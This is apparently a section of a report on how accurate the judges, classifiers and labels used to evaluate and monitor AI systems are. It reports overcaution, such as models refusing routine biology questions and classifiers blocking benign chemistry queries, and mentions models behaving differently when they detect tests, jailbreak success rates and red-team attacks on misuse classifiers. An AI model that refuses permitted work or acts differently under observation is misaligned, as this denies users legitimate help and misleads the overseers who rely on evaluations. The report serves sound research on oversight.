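HateXplain had a large advantage because its training data was similar to the test data. Ofcom concludes only that training on text from the same platform and users greatly improves accuracy, and stresses that the result does not make Perspective a poor classifier in general. The two recall figures alone also do not show how much of the gap comes from different thresholds.

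Perspective's errors also depended on whom the hate speech targeted, and for some ethnic groups it did no better than random guessing. Such uneven errors can mislead studies of whether a platform's new rules have worked. If hate speech shifts from a group that the classifier handles well to one that it handles badly, the measured total will fall even when the true amount stays the same. Ofcom therefore asks researchers who publish such totals to report which classifier they used, how well it performed and how it compares with the alternatives.

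## Accuracy of the labels used to monitor and evaluate AI systems

Wrong labels change a model when it is trained on them, and they also mislead people who read safety reports about the model or its users. These readers may be deciding whether to release the model, tighten a safeguard or close an account, and they usually see only a rate or a list of flags.

### Safety judges and human raters

In a typical safety evaluation, researchers send a model harmful requests, often disguised to get past its training, and a judge marks each reply as harmful or harmless. The share marked harmful is the attack success rate. The researchers validate the judge by asking people to label a sample of the same replies.

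*SARSteer* (2025) tests a safeguard for models that accept speech. Its annotators labelled 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 replies.

| Study | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Share harmful, according to people | Share harmful, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (14%) | 3 of 186 (2%) | 37% | 45% |
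| *Safe in the Future* | 10 of about 75 (13%) | 26 of about 195 (13%) | 72% | 66% |

The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* has a false-positive rate of about 13%, calculated the usual way as the share of harmless replies wrongly flagged as harmful. The paper gives the rate as 3.7% because it divides the ten false alarms by all 270 replies, and it comments that the judge is rarely too strict.

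The difference affects the study's conclusion that its attack success rates are lower bounds. That conclusion holds for the study's sample, where most replies were harmful, so misses outnumbered false alarms. If only 10% of a model's replies were harmful, the same judge would mark about 21% as harmful, about twice the true rate.

*SARSteer* draws the opposite conclusion, that its attack success rates are upper bounds. This is safer because, with its judge's error rates, the measured rate would be too high unless about nine in ten replies were harmful. The paper also infers that, if anything, it underestimated the safeguard's benefit. That follows only if the judge makes the same errors with and without the safeguard, and a safeguard that changes how a model refuses could change those errors.

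Many validations are smaller. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers labelled 80 replies by hand and agreed with their judge of unsafe answers on 91%. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 96%. They agreed with a second judge, which flagged refusals of harmless requests, on 79% of 104 replies. They deliberately picked hard cases, so both judges probably do better on ordinary replies.

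*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It tested four published safety judges on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, using 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. Changing the score at which a reply counts as harmful would not have helped much. When one judge rated replies from a Llama model, it scored a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48–64% of the time, depending on the attack.

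These results do not apply to all replies. The researchers had people label only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because most attempts fail and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. The four judges were therefore tested without the refusals that are easiest to classify. The same selection gives a direct measure of StrongREJECT's precision. People rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or 22%, so nearly four flags in five were wrong. (The study's text attaches 78% to the harmful replies, but its own counts give 22%.)

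False positives accumulate when an attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a model that never gave a harmful reply would have a 63% chance of at least one flag in 1,000 attempts, and a near certainty of one in 10,000. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. It ranked as the most effective attack on a small Gemma model, but as the least effective after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

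Accuracy also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. An overall harm rate can therefore mostly reflect the harms that judges recognise most easily.

No single automated judge is best for every purpose. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, flagged many harmless answers as harmful. A GPT-based judge flagged far fewer but agreed less with people overall.

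### Sensitive questions and reassuring disclaimers

Two mistakes recur in this work, and *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both in its own detector, which uses a model's internal state after the first token of a reply to predict whether the whole reply will be harmful. The detector sometimes flagged safe or evasive replies because the question was sensitive, and it missed harmful replies that came with warnings, disclaimers or hedging.

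They don't show how often either mistake occurred. A detector that works from one token has much less information than a judge with the full reply, but judges make similar mistakes. According to *SARSteer*, its judge raised false alarms because it reacted to the topic of replies whose content was safe. The 26 misses in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* involved subtle forms of harm.

Hiding the request from the judge stops the request itself from triggering a flag. Wang and colleagues did this by showing only the reply to the three language models that supplied their training labels. But some replies make sense only alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a classifier that saw only the reply missed harmful content for this reason, so their newer classifiers process both the request and the reply.

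Disclaimers can also distort comparisons over time. If a new version of a model adds more warnings to equally harmful answers, a judge that relies on tone will miss more of those answers, and the new version will appear safer.

### Misuse classifiers on ordinary traffic

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic developed classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds for earlier versions so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When they ran the final system on live traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

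The 0.05% figure is the share of all exchanges that the classifier flagged. The paper does not report how many of those flags were correct, so the exact false-positive rate is unknown. The flag rate still puts a ceiling on it, since almost all traffic is harmless and the classifier cannot wrongly flag more exchanges than it flags in total. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, cannot be worked out from the flag rate alone. In ten million exchanges, the classifier would flag 5,000. At most 2% of those flags would be correct if 100 of the exchanges really sought help with weapons, and at most 80% if 4,000 did.

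The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version of the system, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 0.05% comes from a direct count of flags. Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, and reported in its account of the first version that the increase was not statistically significant. The newer system probably interrupts fewer people, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

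A classifier with a low average error rate can also have a high error rate for a small group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports false-positive rates of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, which are much harder. If one exchange in a thousand were one of these harder questions, false positives on them would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall flag rate, but a chemist asking them would be blocked about one time in four. The paper also reports that larger classifiers generally produced fewer of these false positives.

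Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic says its classifiers allow only requests that look clearly safe, so they also block a "safety margin" of requests, many of which are benign. The company made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A rise in blocked requests after that release would therefore not be evidence that more users were seeking dangerous help.

*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the company LatchBio, tested whole systems instead of separate classifiers. It reports that on LatchBio's own benchmark, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine biology questions more often than questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. If these refusals were treated as labels for risk, their J would be below zero, which is worse than random guessing. But the risky questions were designed to look innocent,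 and LatchBio could not separate the classifiers' decisions from those of the models behind them.

Measuring how much real misuse these classifiers miss is much harder, because nobody knows how much there is. Cunningham and colleagues instead paid people to attack the system. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 to a newer one. At the older design's failure rate, the newer one would have had about four failures, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. A later version, with a first stage that uses little compute, had five failures in 569,000 queries, which makes a real improvement more likely. These figures come from determined testers, so they can't show what share of ordinary misuse the classifiers catch. They also depend on another automated label, because language models decided whether each answer was detailed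 enough to count as harmful.

A classifier's error rates apply only to the traffic it screens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large set of conversations that went unscreened, so the filters' recall on them was zero, however accurate they were elsewhere.

### Tools that sort usage into categories

Developers also use language models to find out what people do with their products. Anthropic's Clio summarises conversations, groups similar ones and names the groups, so staff can study usage without reading individual chats. Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics and reported in 2024 that it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

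That level of accuracy is good enough to identify the most common uses, but not to count rare ones. Suppose a tool sorts conversations into 20 categories, is right 94% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 19. Each category then wrongly receives about 0.3% of all conversations. A category with a true share of 20% would appear as about 19%, while one with a true share of 0.1% would appear as about 0.4%, or about four times its true share.

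Artificial test data may also make a tool look more accurate than it is. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find statements that a model had made up. A detector scored an F1 of 99.6% when researchers had prompted the model to make the errors, but only 66–69% when the errors had arisen naturally. That study is about made-up statements, but artificial conversations could similarly have clearer topics than real ones, in which people change the subject or never say what they want.

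*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined files in which programmers give coding agents standing instructions, and measured what share of the security rules in them had a matching built-in control that could enforce the rule. A classifier put the share at 16.6%, almost four times the 4.4% that human annotators reached after settling their disagreements under a strict standard. The classifier found every rule that the annotators accepted (100% recall), but its precision was only 35%, so validating it on recall alone would not have revealed the overcount.

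The annotators agreed with each other on 111 of 115 rules, so carelessness does not explain the gap. Most of the uncertainty came from how strictly they defined a match, so a larger sample would not resolve it.

### What a panel's agreement is worth

Evaluators often use several judges and treat agreement as confirmation. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine leading models from seven developers, used as judges, were worth only about two independent judges. The models judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people.

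For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is approximately

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel was correct on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was correct on 71.8%.

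Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, as the most strongly correlated pair of judges was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the judges to reason before answering slightly increased the correlation. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem on safety data. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the safer of two answers in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.60, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.37 independent votes. The judges were right 71% of the time on average and their majority vote 68%, although a gap that small may be chance.

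Wrong gold labels could account for part of this correlation. If the recorded answer is wrong, three good judges will all disagree with it and appear to share a mistake. PKU-SafeRLHF may have this problem because both answers are harmful in most of its pairs, so it is often debatable which one is safer. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the gold labels on another dataset and found little change in the correlation, but they used ten weaker judges, which made far more errors of their own.

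Rare incidents show the practical effect most clearly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and each of three judges flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones. An overseer trusts a flag only if all three judges agree. In the middle row, the judges give the same verdict for a shared reason 56% of the time and otherwise decide independently. This produces the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured for the three leading models on a general benchmark.

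| Judges' errors | Harmful, flagged by all three | Harmless, flagged by all three | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73 | 1 | 98% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 82 | 278 | 23% |
| Identical | 90 | 495 | 15% |

With the measured correlation between judges' errors, more than three quarters of unanimous flags are false alarms, and the second and third judges add little to the first. If the errors were independent, a unanimous flag would almost certainly be correct. Real judges may share errors in a more complicated way than this calculation assumes, so the middle row gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

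Published judges that specialise in safety also share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three of the four judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth was usually wrong as well. On several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

This also weakens the case for the common practice of treating unanimous verdicts as gold labels. Wang and colleagues kept only replies on which their three judges agreed, which removed 19% of about 7,000. The remaining labels are probably more accurate, but they still include mistakes that all three judges made, and they can't show how well a detector handles the replies on which the judges disagreed.

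Mixing strong and weak judges helped somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel had 3.1 effective votes on the safety pairs, and its majority was right 71% of the time. On the general benchmark, however, the majority vote of the three leading models alone was more accurate than the mixed panel's (93.3% against 91.5%), because the extra votes came from much weaker judges.

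### When a changed judge looks like a changed model

Suppose that 2% of a model's replies are harmful, and an automated judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones. The measured harm rate will be 6.7%. If the developer switches to a judge with the same recall but a 2% false-positive rate, the measured rate will fall to 3.8%, a drop of more than 40%, even though the model has not changed.

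The rule for combining judges' verdicts can affect the results as much as the model being tested does, even when the judges stay the same. Wang and colleagues published how many of their three judges flagged each reply. The table uses their counts for about 650 replies from each of two models to requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests and attempts to disguise them.

| A reply counts as harmful if | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
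|---|---|---|
| At least one judge flags it | 46% | 35% |
| At least two judges flag it | 34% | 27% |
| All three judges flag it | 24% | 17% |

Qwen3 looks safer than Llama under every rule. But if one report required all three flags for Llama and another required only one for Qwen3, Llama would look safer, at 24% against 35% for Qwen3. The four judges in the image study described earlier produced a similar spread for a single model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between safety judges' verdicts, so it reports its results under several judges in case an improvement under one does not hold under another.

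How undecided cases are counted can change a result even more. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system that can block a message, allow it or refer it to a human reviewer. If referrals count as flags, the system has a recall of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70%. If only blocks count, the same run has a recall of 0.80% and a false-positive rate of 1.51%, meaning the system blocked a larger share of harmless messages than of malicious ones. The system sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer, which neither pair of figures shows.

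Judges that refuse to answer cause a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked language models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to screen 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the benign ones. The measured recall differs about tenfold depending on whether those refusals are dropped or counted as warnings. A refusal is some evidence that a sequence is dangerous, but it does not establish that the model recognised the danger.

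Counts of rare incidents are especially unreliable because most flags can be wrong even when the classifier is accurate, as the base-rate example at the start showed. If a developer reports 500 flagged incidents one month and 600 the next, the extra 100 could come from more misuse, more users, a lower flagging threshold or a new topic that triggers false alarms. The prevalence correction described earlier helps only if the developer has measured the classifier's error rates on similar traffic.

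Accurate labels can also mislead if the test is unrepresentative. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Such models may behave differently when tested, so a judge could label every test reply correctly and still give a false picture of the deployed model.

### What a report should disclose

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for the verifiers used in training. It includes the verifier's version, both error rates with an interval, and the share of invalid responses. Readers of safety reports need this information and more.

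| What to disclose | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The judge's version, prompt and threshold, and any change since the last report | Readers may mistake a new judge for a new model |
| What the rate counts and what it divides by, including referrals, refusals and invalid verdicts | The same run can support opposite conclusions |
| False positives as a share of harmless items, and misses as a share of harmful items, with intervals | Readers cannot correct the rate or apply it to a safer or more dangerous model |
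| How the researchers chose the validation sample, who labelled it and how often they agreed | An easy or preselected sample can make a judge look much better or worse than it is |
| Error rates by language, subject and type of harm | A good average can hide a group whose content the judge often mislabels |
| For rare incidents, how many flags people checked and how many they confirmed | Most of the count may be false alarms |
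| For a panel, each judge's results and how often the judges were wrong together | Readers may count three votes as three independent pieces of evidence |
| The share of traffic that the labeller screened | Unscreened conversations look like safe ones |

When a developer changes judges, it should also run the old and new ones on the same replies, so that readers can separate the effect of the new judge from any change in the model. If it uses a panel of judges, it should count each reply once when testing whether two systems differ. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where counting each item once did not.

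Much of this is easy to publish. Readers can calculate the precision, recall and false-positive rate of *SARSteer*'s judge from the four counts in the paper's validation table. They can also use those counts to estimate how much the judge would overstate harm in a model with a different share of harmful replies.
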